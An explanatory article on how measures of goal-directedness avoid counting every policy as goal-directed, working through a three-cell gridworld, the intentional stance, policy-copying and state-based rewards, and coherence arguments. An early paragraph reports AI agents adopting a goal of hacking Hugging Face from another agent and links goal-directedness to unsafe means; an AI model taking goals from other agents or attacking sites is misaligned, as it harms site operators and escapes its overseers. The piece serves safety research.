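# How measures of goal-directedness avoid counting every policy as goal-directed

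## What does a measure of goal-directedness measure?

A measure of goal-directedness takes a description of how a system behaves and returns a number for how well that behaviour fits the hypothesis that the system pursues some goal. The system may be an animal, a thermostat, a chess program or an AI agent built on a language model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its measure with a mouse in a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse heads for the cheese whichever side it is on, the hypothesis that its goal is to reach the cheese predicts its movements well, and the mouse scores high. If the mouse wanders at random, the hypothesis predicts its movements no better than chance, and the mouse scores zero.

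Much of the recent work comes from AI safety, where one worry is that a trained system may pursue a goal that nobody intended. Knowing how a system was trained is not enough to identify its goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes that a system trained to maximise a certain reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal in use, especially when conditions differ from those of training. Knowing what the human operator wanted does not always help either. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, from another AI agent rather than a person. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, treat goal-directedness as a precondition of the danger, since a system that pursues nothing coherently will not coherently pursue the wrong thing. Everitt, Gârbacea and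 colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, link excessive goal-directedness to systems that use unsafe or unethical means to reach a distant goal. A reliable test would therefore be useful, but the field has no established method for attributing goals, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

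### Three cells in a row

Researchers have tested most of these measures in gridworlds, simulated boards on which a system moves from cell to cell. A board of three cells in a row, L, M and R, is enough to show how the measures work.

The cells are the *states*. At each step the system takes an *action*. At L it can stay or move right, at M it can move left, stay or move right, and at R it can move left or stay. A *transition* rule gives the next state for each state and action. Here every move succeeds, but in other worlds, such as one with a slippery floor, the rule may give only the probability of each possible next state. States, actions and transitions, with a reward when one is specified, make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). This is the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. "Markov" means that the next state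 depends only on the present state and action.

A *policy* specifies which action the system takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each cell, so this world has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 deterministic policies. The notation (right, right, stay) means the policy that moves right at L and M and stays at R.

A *reward* assigns a number to each step. In the general form, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the number may depend on the state, the action and the next state. A *state-based reward* depends only on the state. The *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The value of a policy from a given cell is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects from there. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has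 a higher value from any starting cell, and *strictly optimal* if it is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the reward is 1 for each step spent in R and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A system that stays in R collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under (right, right, stay), the value is 9 from M and 8.1 from L. Any other policy does worse from at least one cell, so this one is strictly optimal.

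With a smaller reward added at the other end, L gives 1 per step, M gives 0 and R gives 2. A system that starts in L gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ) by staying and 1 + 2γ²/(1 − γ) by crossing to R. Crossing is better exactly when γ is above one half. A patient system therefore leaves L and an impatient one stays, even though both have the same reward function, so anyone who infers a goal from behaviour also has to assume something about patience.

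### The intentional stance

The idea of identifying goals through successful prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and goals it ought to have, and predicts that it will do what serves those goals. Dennett's main example was the chess computer. The best machines of the day were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, but an opponent could often anticipate their moves by looking for the most rational one.

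In 1971 Dennett left aside whether the machine really has beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that a system is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. It is also a matter of degree, so one can try to compute it.

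Dennett saw that the definition might count everything as a rational agent. The lectern in a lecture hall could be treated as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put comes true every time. Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as an agent adds no predictive power. We already knew what it would do, and "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit in a quite unprincipled way". So attributing a goal to something is justified only if doing so predicts its behaviour better than an alternative would.

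Measuring how much a goal improves predictions of behavior requires a baseline for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict human beings from physics alone and would have no use for beliefs and desires. Dennett replied that such a Martian might foresee each finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, yet fail to notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. I find no fault in this reply, but it leaves a practical problem for anyone who wants a number. A goal could not improve on predictions made from complete physics, so a measure needs either a weaker baseline or some credit for brevity as well as accuracy.

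Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure. Dennett could agree that the observer chooses the model but still hold that, once it is chosen, its success is a matter of fact. They would then disagree only about whether the observer has any better basis than taste for choosing a model.

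### Which goal, and how much of one

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, an older line of research, also infers goals from behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* poses the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Given a system that follows (right, right, stay), such an algorithm might return a reward function that assigns reward for being in R.

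Inverse reinforcement learning identifies which goal a system has, assuming it has one. If a system tosses a coin at every step, a method that assumes optimal behaviour must still return some reward, even if that reward is zero everywhere and leaves all 12 policies tied. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the point that inverse reinforcement learning does not determine whether the system should be classed as an agent at all. A measure of goal-directedness is meant to fill that gap. It may search through many possible goals, but it reports how well the best of them accounts for the behaviour.

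Both questions are difficult because, as Levine mentions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a picture of the world. A system that goes to R and stays there may want R and have an accurate map, or it may want L and have a map with the two ends swapped. In small gridworlds, researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the system's map is accurate.

### Three choices

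Any measure of goal-directedness depends on three choices: which rewards count as candidate goals, how an agent pursuing a goal is supposed to behave, and which *baseline*, or rival account of the behaviour, the goal-based account must outperform. A small calculation illustrates all three.

An observer watches a system act once in each cell. The system moves right at L, moves right at M and stays at R. The only candidate goal is to be in R. The observer assumes that a system with this goal takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random among the remaining actions. The baseline is a system that chooses among all available actions with equal probability. The observed actions have probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under the goal hypothesis and 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.083, under the baseline, a ratio of about 8.7. Had the system stayed put in all three cells, its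 actions would have had probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0045 under the goal hypothesis, far below the baseline's 0.083, and the observer would have had no reason to think that its goal was to be in R.

These verdicts depend on the assumed error rate, the baseline and the candidate goals. If the pursuer is assumed never to err, the factor rises from 8.7 to 12, but a single wrong move would reduce it to zero. If the baseline is different, for example a mechanical device that moves right unless a wall blocks it, it predicts all three actions with certainty and so does better than the goal. If the observer also allows a reward for every "stay" as a candidate, the system that never moves scores 8.7 as well.

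Published measures differ on all three counts. In the table, a *utility function* assigns a score to a whole course of events, usually the sum of its rewards, and a *sparse reward* is zero everywhere except in a few states or transitions.

| Measure | Candidate goals | Assumed pursuer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | One given utility function, a class of them, or all functions of chosen variables | As random as possible for a given level of success, at whichever level fits best | Uniformly random actions |
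| Orseau and colleagues, gridworld experiments | Reaching one of four coloured balloons | Takes a best action, apart from an unknown share of errors | Devices that react to their last move and the cell ahead |
| Xu and Rivera | Rewards drawn at random, sparse ones in some versions | Near-optimal | Policies drawn at random, or policies for rewards that are not sparse |
| Everitt and colleagues | The task that the experimenter sets | Makes full use of the abilities it has | Uniformly random actions |

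The assumed pursuer needs some room for error because, as Arghal and colleagues note, a system that keeps missing a target may lack the ability to hit it rather than the goal of hitting it. Dennett recommended starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as the case requires. The error rates in the table are numerical versions of that revision.

Everitt and colleagues deal with ability more directly. They test a language model on the separate parts of a task, estimate from the results how well it could do on the whole, and compare that with how well it does:

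goal-directedness = (achieved − random) / (attainable − random)

Here "achieved" is the model's average return on the task, "random" is the return from random actions, and "attainable" is the estimated return if the model used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, and a score of 0 means no better than chance. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 fell short of 1. Many could estimate the height of a block fairly well when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was one step towards building a tower. This score compares performance, not predictions. Because the experimenter supplies the goal, the score doesn't require a search for one, but it also can't detect a goal that nobody assigned.

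A measure meant to find unintended goals has to try many candidates, but if it allows every reward, every policy has a goal that fits it perfectly. Take the policy (right, left, left), which shuttles between L and M for no obvious purpose. Define a reward that gives 1 whenever the system makes the move this policy prescribes and 0 for any other move. The policy is strictly optimal for that reward, and the same recipe gives a *policy-copying reward* for each of the other 11 policies. These rewards are chosen to fit the behaviour, as the lectern's desire was. In the calculation above, they let all 12 policies beat random action by the same factor of 8.7, so allowing every reward is enough to give all the policies the same score, even with the pursuer and the baseline unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any proposed measure needs a way to avoid this result, which they compare to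 overfitting, where a model fits its data so closely that it explains nothing further.

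## Why is every policy optimal for some reward?

An observer can find a goal for any policy in at least four ways: by choosing a reward under which all policies tie, a reward for taking the policy's own actions, a reward for an exact history, or a set of beliefs on which every other action leads to disaster. Each construction takes only a few lines to prove. A safeguard that blocks one may not block another.

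### Rewards under which everything ties

Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, whatever the system does. In the three-cell world with γ = 0.9, every policy then earns a discounted total of 10 from any starting cell, so all 12 are optimal, and so is any policy that chooses at random. The same argument holds for any constant reward c, where the total is c/(1 − γ), in any environment where runs never end.

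Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward *trivial* if all policies have the same value under it. A trivial reward can still vary from step to step. Assign the numbers 0, 10 and 20 to L, M and R, write Φ(s) for the number of cell s, and let the reward for a step from s to s′ be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The system then gets 9 for moving from L to M and 8 for moving from M to R. It loses 10 or 11 for moving back, and a little for staying in M or R. Although this reward seems to favor going right, the discounted total is −Φ of the starting cell for every policy, because the first term of each step's reward cancels the second term of the next. From L the total is therefore 0. Walking to R and staying there earns 9 + 7.2 − 16.2 = 0, the same as staying in L.

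The form of a reward does not show whether it is trivial, so anyone who wants to exclude trivial rewards has to look for ties between policies. The example also shows why more than one reward always fits a policy. Adding a term of this kind, which researchers call potential shaping, to any other reward does not change which policies are optimal.

Trivial rewards cause little trouble for a measure that compares predictions. A trivial reward makes all actions equally good, so an observer has no reason to expect one more than another. The goal hypothesis then gives the same predictions as a baseline of uniformly random action, and the ratio between them is 1. Trivial rewards are a problem only for a definition that requires nothing more than that some reward make the policy optimal.

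### Rewards that copy the policy

The policy-copying reward is more troublesome, because it can make a policy strictly optimal. Skalse and colleagues use such a reward to prove that every policy, in any environment with states, actions and transitions, is optimal for some reward. Their reward is 0 for any action the policy might take in the current state and −1 for any other action. A system that follows the policy gets a total reward of 0. The policy is optimal because no action has a reward above 0, so no total can be higher.

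If the policy is deterministic, it is also the only optimal one. Any other policy must differ from it in at least one cell, and starting in that cell risks a loss on the first step that no later step can make up for. The version with rewards of 1 and 0 adds 1 to each step, and so 10 to each total. In that version, the policy (right, left, left), which shuttles between L and M, gets 10 from every starting cell under its own copying reward. Under the same reward, (right, right, stay), which was strictly optimal when the reward was for being in R, gets 1 from L and 0 from M or R.

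The proof doesn't depend on where the moves lead. If the floor were slippery, or "right" took the system to a random cell, the same policy would still be optimal for the same reward. When L gave a reward of 1 and R gave 2, the discount factor γ determined whether the system should cross the board, but with the copying reward, the same policy is optimal for every γ, including 0. A system that maximized the copying reward wouldn't need a map or foresight, because each correct action is rewarded immediately, so few people would say it was pursuing a goal.

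The claim of strict optimality depends on which states the system can start in. Skalse and colleagues give each policy a single value, averaged over the possible starting states, and note that a policy's behaviour in states it never reaches cannot affect how often it visits the others. If every run begins in L, then (right, left, left) and (right, left, stay) tie, because neither reaches R. The copying reward has a unique optimal policy only if every cell is a possible start, as it is under the definition of optimality used here.

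Policies that involve chance are a partial exception, because some reward makes each of them optimal but no reward makes one better than every other policy. Suppose that at M the system tosses a coin to choose between left and right. The copying reward penalizes neither move, so always going left is also optimal, and so is going left 70% of the time. If a system chooses at random among all actions in every cell, its copying reward is zero everywhere and all policies tie again. No other reward would single out the coin-tossing policy either. If one move from M were worth more than the other, always making that move would do better than tossing the coin, and if the two were worth the same, always going left would do equally well.

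This exception disappears if the observer allows the pursuer to make mistakes, as most published measures do. Take a pursuer that looks only one step ahead and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's reward. Suppose the policy at M goes left with probability 0.6, stays with probability 0.1 and goes right with probability 0.3. If the rewards for these actions are ln 0.6, ln 0.1 and ln 0.3, the pursuer chooses them with the same probabilities as the policy. Setting each reward to the natural log of the action's probability works for any policy that gives every action some chance. Whether randomness prevents an observer from constructing a reward to fit a policy therefore depends on the kind of pursuer the observer assumes.

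### Rewards on histories

The policies so far depend only on the current cell. A system with a memory might wait in L for two steps, walk to R, come back and stop. No rule that assigns one action to each cell describes this behaviour, since the system does different things in L at different times. An observer can still write the behaviour into a reward by letting the reward depend on the *history*, the whole sequence of states and actions so far. Skalse and colleagues credit Jan Leike and colleagues with showing in 2018 that a reward of this broader kind can make any desired behaviour optimal. They present their own proof as the counterpart for policies without memory and rewards on single steps.

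One way to write the reward is to give 1 at each step as long as the entire history, including the present action, agrees with the policy. After the first deviation the system gets nothing, even if its later actions match the policy. This rule is stricter than necessary in a world where runs never end, because the observer could reward each correct action separately and a deviation would still lose reward that no later step could make up.

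The harsh rule, under which the first deviation forfeits all later reward, matters when a run can end. For example, a policy might walk into a pit on the third step, ending the run, but specify staying put if the system is somehow still on the board afterwards. If each correct action gives a reward of 1, the policy gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 before the run ends. A rival that sidesteps the pit on the third step loses 0.81, but then stays put forever and gets the full reward for each later step, for a total of 10 − 0.81 = 9.19. The rival scores higher than the policy that the reward was supposed to make optimal, because it stays on the board and can perform more correct actions. Under the harsh rule, the rival gets only 1.9, and the original policy is optimal again.

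Penalizing wrong actions, as Skalse and colleagues do, solves the same problem without making a policy give up reward when it ends its run early. The policy gets 0 and the rival gets −0.81. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is optimal when all runs are equally long, but it can when a system is able to prolong its own run.

These two remedies have different implications for a system that somebody has pushed off course. Under the forfeit rule, a system that has deviated once can no longer gain or lose reward, so anything it does next is optimal. Under the charging rule, each further wrong action reduces the reward, so the reward also determines how the system would behave after a disturbance. This difference matters to an experimenter who tests for goals by moving the mouse and watching where it goes.

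In a deterministic world with a fixed starting point, the observer can even assign a utility of 1 to the complete course of events that occurred and 0 to all others. Whatever the system did, its behaviour is then optimal for that utility function.

### Beliefs that copy the policy

An observer can also leave the goal alone and choose the beliefs. Suppose the shuttling system wants only to stay out of a pit, and believes that every move except right at L, left at M and left at R will drop it into the pit for good. If each step outside the pit earns a reward of 1 and each step inside earns 0, the system expects 10 from shuttling. Departing from the routine in any cell would earn it only 1 more, for the step it takes before it falls. This reward is state-based and the same for all 12 policies. The information about which policy to follow is now in the beliefs instead of the reward, so restricting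 the rewards achieves little if the observer may choose the beliefs freely.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a general version of this construction in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, with the proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They draw on Dennett but do not claim to capture everything he meant. They define a system as anything that receives sensor readings and produces actions, possibly using memory or randomness. An observer interprets a system as an agent by pairing it with an imagined environment. At each step, the environment returns a reading and a signal of success or no success, which the system cannot see. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would have a higher probability of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents both the goals and the beliefs that the observer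 attributes to the system, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

Every system has some interpretation of this kind. In an environment where success never occurs, which McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, every behaviour is optimal because every behaviour has zero probability of success, just as every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward. McGregor and colleagues prove that the behaviours that are *uniquely* optimal for some imagined environment are exactly the deterministic ones.

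To show that every deterministic behaviour qualifies, they build an environment that tests whether a system follows a given policy. At each step, the environment returns a random reading and gives success with probability 3/4. This continues until the system acts differently from the policy, when the environment turns into doom and success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy has a (1/4)ⁿ probability of no success in n steps. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the system is certain to succeed in the long run. A system that deviates on the first step gets only one chance, and fails with probability 1/4. Even a rare deviation leaves some chance of failure. If there are three equally likely readings and the system deviates only on the second step, after one particular reading, it fails with probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/48.

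The figure of 3/4 could be any probability strictly between 0 and 1, but the randomness is necessary. If success were certain by some step, the system could do anything afterwards without lowering its chance of success, so many behaviours would be optimal. If some reading could never occur, the system's response to it would make no difference. An environment that singles out one behaviour therefore has to keep success uncertain and every reading possible for as long as the system follows the policy.

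The other half of the theorem is that no behaviour involving chance can be uniquely optimal. Such a behaviour is a mixture of other behaviours, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. An average cannot exceed all the numbers in it, so at least one of the components does at least as well as the mixture.

This half can fail if the observer also attributes limited abilities to the system. McGregor and colleagues give a version of the classic absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look alike, and the driver cannot remember having passed any. A driver who always turns off leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns off does not leave at all. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit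 is therefore uniquely optimal among drivers without memory. A driver with memory could always succeed by continuing once and then turning off.

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If an agent is a system that is uniquely optimal for some imagined environment, then the only distinctive feature of its behaviour is that it is deterministic. A clock is deterministic too, so on this definition an observer cannot tell agents from such devices by behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues try to tell agents from devices by watching them move around a gridworld, and McGregor and colleagues write in the companion paper that their own results call into question whether this is possible in principle.

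That criticism is too strong for the gridworld experiments. Orseau and colleagues allow only four candidate goals, one for each balloon, and their list doesn't include an imagined environment that punishes every departure from a routine. The companion paper acknowledges that their method presupposes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. The theorem does show that such a test needs a list of candidates, because without one every deterministic device would also count as an agent. The test's result therefore depends on how the experimenter drew up the list.

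### Coherence and goal-directedness

The same constructions are central to a dispute about whether advanced AI must pursue goals. The dispute began with *coherence arguments*, which hold that a system with inconsistent preferences is open to exploitation. For example, a trader might pay a penny to swap a pear for a plum, another to swap the plum for a fig, and a third to swap the fig for the original pear. The trader then has the same pear and three fewer pennies. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern adds that if preferences over lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. Some people in AI safety concluded that a very capable system would not leave itself open to exploitation, so it must act as a maximiser of expected utility and therefore be goal-directed.

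Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step. Ronny Fernandez sets out the objection in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The constructions above establish the first premise. A robot that twitches at random and a program that always picks the option labelled "A" are enough to support the second. Neither seems to want anything, yet each maximises a utility function that favours exactly the history it produces.

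The trader's choices can also be coherent if utilities are defined over histories. If the trader wants to go round the circle of trades, then three pennies is a fair price, and nobody has exploited the trader. So once histories count as outcomes, no sequence of choices can prove that a system is incoherent.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that they meant utilities over ordinary outcomes, such as how much fruit and money the trader ends up with, not over complete histories. The circle of trades is then a loss, and a system that avoids such losses begins to look goal-directed. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern applies to any set of outcomes, including complete histories. Anyone who wants to exclude histories needs a separate reason to expect that an AI system will have preferences about results of this kind.

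Developers increasingly train AI systems by scoring the results of long tasks, which tends to weed out systems that repeat themselves without making progress. Systems trained this way are therefore quite likely to be directed towards results. Shah's objection does not affect this sort of argument, because it rests on facts about how people build AI rather than on a theorem about rational choice.

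Fernandez considers Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace argues that Shah addresses what coherence logically implies, while the practical question is how it changes probabilities. Coherence could make goal-directed behaviour much more likely without ruling out any other behaviour.

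Grace is right about the logic, but the size of the change depends on which goals were likely to begin with, as the three-cell world shows. Suppose an observer knows only that a system follows the strictly optimal policy for some reward. If the 12 policy-copying rewards are equally likely, each of the 12 policies has probability 1/12, and the observer has learned nothing. If instead the reward is for being in L, in M or in R, with equal probability, only three policies remain, each with probability 1/3: (stay, left, left), (right, stay, left) and (right, right, stay). The shuttling policy has probability zero. Both cases assume optimality, so the observer learns something in the second case only because of the assumption about which rewards the system might have.

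### A representation is not a prediction

These results show that a description in terms of goals exists, but not that it helps anyone predict what the system will do. An observer must already know a policy to write down its copying reward, and so learns nothing new about the policy from that reward.

Suppose the observer sees the system move right at L and stay at M, and must then predict what it will do at R. If the candidates are the copying rewards, two of them fit these actions, those for (right, stay, left) and (right, stay, stay). Nothing favours one over the other, so the observer gives moving left and staying even odds at R, which is no better than assuming the system acts at random. If the candidates are rewards for being in one particular cell, only the reward for M fits, and the observer predicts a move left at R with probability 0.9, given the error rate assumed earlier. Both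 sets of candidates contain a reward that fits the observed actions perfectly, but only the rewards for being in a cell help the observer predict the next action.

Extending the board has a similar effect. If we add a fourth cell to the right of R, a system that wants to be in M should move left from it, and the observer can work that out without having seen the system there. The copying reward has no entry for the new cell until someone finds out what the policy does there.

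McGregor and colleagues recognise that their framework determines which goals and beliefs an observer can consistently attribute to a system, but not which attributions are better. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. They say the framework is missing a crucial component, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that this component has to do with limits on what a system can compute or remember.

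McGregor and colleagues also compare their theorem with older ones about preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from an agent's preferences and derive a utility function that is unique except for a change of scale. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, and very different imagined environments can single out the same behaviour. One may describe a system that is looking for food, and another a system that is terrified of doing anything but what it does. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour in every possible situation, so observing the system's behaviour cannot tell us which is correct.

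The same problem can affect even a measure designed to favor good predictions. In small environments, the researcher often gives the measure the complete policy, with an action or action probabilities for every state, so no state is left for a test like the one with cell R. Because the data already include everything the system would do, a copying reward scores as well as a real goal. The measure therefore has to restrict the candidate goals in advance or penalize those with long descriptions.

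## Which policies can rewards on states alone explain?

The simplest way to restrict the candidate goals is to allow only state-based rewards. This rules out the policy-copying reward, which is given for particular actions. In a deterministic world, where each action leads to one known next state, a policy is strictly optimal for some state-based reward if and only if the states can be ranked so that each next state the policy chooses is above every alternative available at that point.

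### The ranking test

V(s) is the largest discounted total reward that a system can collect starting from state s. If the system acts optimally afterwards, an action that leads from s to s′ is worth r(s) + γV(s′). The system gets r(s) whichever action it takes, so the values of two actions differ only if the states they lead to differ in V. In every state, a strictly optimal policy therefore takes an action that leads to a state with a higher V than any other action would. Ranking the states by V thus gives a ranking of the required kind.

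To prove the converse, suppose such a ranking exists, and give each state any number V(s) that respects it. Then set

r(s) = V(s) − γ max V(s′),

where the maximum is over the states that the system can reach from s in one step. It follows that V(s) = r(s) + γ max V(s′), which is the equation that the best achievable totals satisfy. No other numbers satisfy it. If there were two solutions, and the largest gap between them in any state were d, the equation would limit the gap in every state to γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0. The numbers V(s) are therefore the true values under this reward, and the best action in each state is the one that leads to the highest-ranked next state, which is the policy's own action.

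Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, uses the same argument for a related reward and also gives the condition for worlds that involve chance. In those worlds, a policy is optimal if its action always leads to an expected V at least as high as any other action's. The order of the states by V may then not be enough to determine which action is optimal. For example, the choice between M for certain and a coin toss between L and R depends on how far apart the three values are.

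The ranking test does not involve γ, so the same policies pass for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, although the rewards that fit them may differ. At γ = 0, a state-based reward gives every action in a state the same value, so no policy is strictly optimal if any state offers more than one action. A copying reward still makes the policy it copies strictly optimal at γ = 0. A state-based reward can favour an action only because of where the action leads, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a goal.

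### Five of the twelve policies

Three cells have six strict rankings. The two with M at the top give the same policy, because a system that can always get to M never has to choose between L and R. That leaves five policies. The rewards in the table come from the formula above, with γ = 0.9 and the values 3, 2 and 1 for the first-, second- and third-ranked cells.

| Policy | What it does | Ranking | Reward in L, M, R |
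|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, left, left) | Goes to L | L > M > R | 0.3, −0.7, −0.8 |
| (right, stay, left) | Goes to M | M > L > R | −0.7, 0.3, −1.7 |
| (right, right, stay) | Goes to R | R > M > L | −0.8, −0.7, 0.3 |
| (stay, left, stay) | Stays at either end, goes left from M | L > R > M | 0.3, −1.7, 0.2 |
| (stay, right, stay) | Stays at either end, goes right from M | R > L > M | 0.2, −1.7, 0.3 |

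The last two policies also have natural explanations, though they may look less purposeful. The policy (stay, right, stay) makes sense if the reward in R is slightly higher than in L, but the reward in M is so low that a system already in L does better by staying there than by crossing M. The impatient system described earlier, which stayed in L for a reward of 1 per step when R offered 2, also follows this policy.

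Rewards on states alone cannot explain the shuttling policy (right, left, left). It moves from L to M when it could have stayed at L, so M must rank above L, but it also moves from M to L when it could have stayed at M, so L must rank above M. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give an example of the same conflict in a slightly larger world. They note that no state-based reward makes it uniquely optimal to alternate between two states if the system could stay in either. Alternating collects the two rewards in turn, so staying in the state with the higher reward would be better, or just as good if the rewards are equal.

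### Policies that are optimal only through ties

The shuttle is still optimal, though not strictly, for a reward of 1 in L and M and 0 in R. Under that reward the system only has to keep out of R, and how it divides its time between L and M makes no difference. Three more of the seven failing policies are optimal in the same way. (stay, stay, left) also keeps out of R, while (right, stay, stay) and (right, right, left) keep out of L.

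The policy that never moves is optimal only if the reward is the same in all three cells. It stays in L when it could go to M, in M when it could go to L or R, and in R when it could go to M. These choices are all optimal only if the three cells have equal values, which requires equal rewards. The policies (stay, right, left) and (right, left, stay) are also optimal only for a constant reward.

A constant reward fits all 12 policies, so restricting rewards to states excludes none of them unless the measure also discounts ties, as a comparison of predictions does. The pursuer assumed earlier chooses a best action nine times in ten. If it chooses with equal probability among actions tied for best, and its goal is to stay out of R, it shuttles with probability 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.20. This is 2.4 times the probability under random action, which is 0.083.

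Restricting rewards to states lets the measure distinguish between policies. With copying rewards, all 12 policies beat random action by a factor of 8.7. With state-based rewards, the five policies in the table still score 8.7, the four that keep away from one end score 2.4, and the remaining three score 1.

These scores assume a fixed error rate. If the observer may choose the error rate to fit the behaviour, the score for never moving rises from 1 to about 1.8, because the system then resembles one whose goal is to be at either end but which errs a third of the time, and happens to err at M. The score for the shuttle rises to 3 and the score for the five policies in the table rises to 12, so the order doesn't change.

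Rewards on states alone also restrict which actions can tie as optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if rewards may depend on actions, then for any choice of a non-empty set of actions in each state, some reward makes exactly those actions optimal. The three-cell world has 3 × 7 × 3 = 63 such choices, and rewards on the cells alone can produce only 11 of them.

### Pursuers that make mistakes

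If the pursuer makes mistakes, action-dependent rewards can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a stronger result for a pursuer that plans ahead and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(action's value/λ), where λ is a constant. For any policy with nonzero probability for every action, the observer can assign any value to each state and still find a reward that produces both the policy and those values.

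They explain the result by counting. The three-cell world has seven pairs of a cell and an action, so an action-dependent reward consists of seven numbers. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in each cell, so four numbers determine the policy, three fewer than the reward has. A state-based reward has only three numbers, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, which leaves two numbers to match the policy's four.

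A reward on states alone constrains this pursuer's odds of moving. The odds of moving from L to M rather than staying depend only on V(M) − V(L), and the odds of moving from M to L rather than staying depend on the same difference with the sign reversed. If the system is nine times as likely to move right as to stay when it is in L, it must be nine times as likely to stay as to move left when it is in M. So a state-based reward cannot explain the shuttle, which usually moves from L to M and usually moves from M to L, even if the pursuer makes mistakes.

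### What counts as a state

The shuttle failed because the system can choose between L and M from either of those cells, and it chose differently in each. This conflict could not arise if no two states offered the same choice. Suppose "stay" is not available, so the system must move right from L, left from R, and either way from M. Only two policies remain, and both are strictly optimal for some state-based reward. Going left from M, which produces the shuttle, is the best way to spend time in L when the system cannot stay there.

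An observer can create the same freedom without changing the cells by putting more information into the state. Suppose the state includes the time, so that L at step 4 and L at step 5 are different states. For any single run, some reward on these states makes that run strictly optimal from its starting point. For the run L, M, L, M and so on, let the reward be 1 for being in L at even times or in M at odd times, and 0 otherwise. The run collects 10, and every other run from L misses at least one of the rewards.

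The shuttling policy as a whole still fails. A system that starts in M at time 0 and shuttles is always in the wrong cell and collects nothing. If it waited in M for one step first, it would be in the right cell from then on and collect 9. Changing the reward does not help, because the system can reach both L and M from either cell at every time step, and the shuttle goes to M from L and to L from M. Among policies that ignore the clock, the same five pass as before. In a world with a clock, an experimenter who records a single run can always find a state-based reward that fits it, and must restart the system from other cells to test the goal at all.

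Adding the last move to the state has a larger effect. A system that has just arrived in M from L is then in a different state from one that stayed in M or came from R. Each of the seven cell-action pairs leads to its own state, so choices made in different cells never lead to the same next state. Each of the 12 policies is therefore strictly optimal for some state-based reward. For the shuttle, the observer gives 1 for being in M after a move right or left, 1 for being in L after a move left, and 0 otherwise. This is the copying reward, delivered one step late.

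The larger state also allows new policies, because the system can now act differently in the same cell depending on how it got there. This brings the number of deterministic policies to 432. The ranking test excludes all but the 12 that ignore the last move, since two states with the same cell offer the same next states. The restriction still excludes policies, but no longer any that it was meant to exclude.

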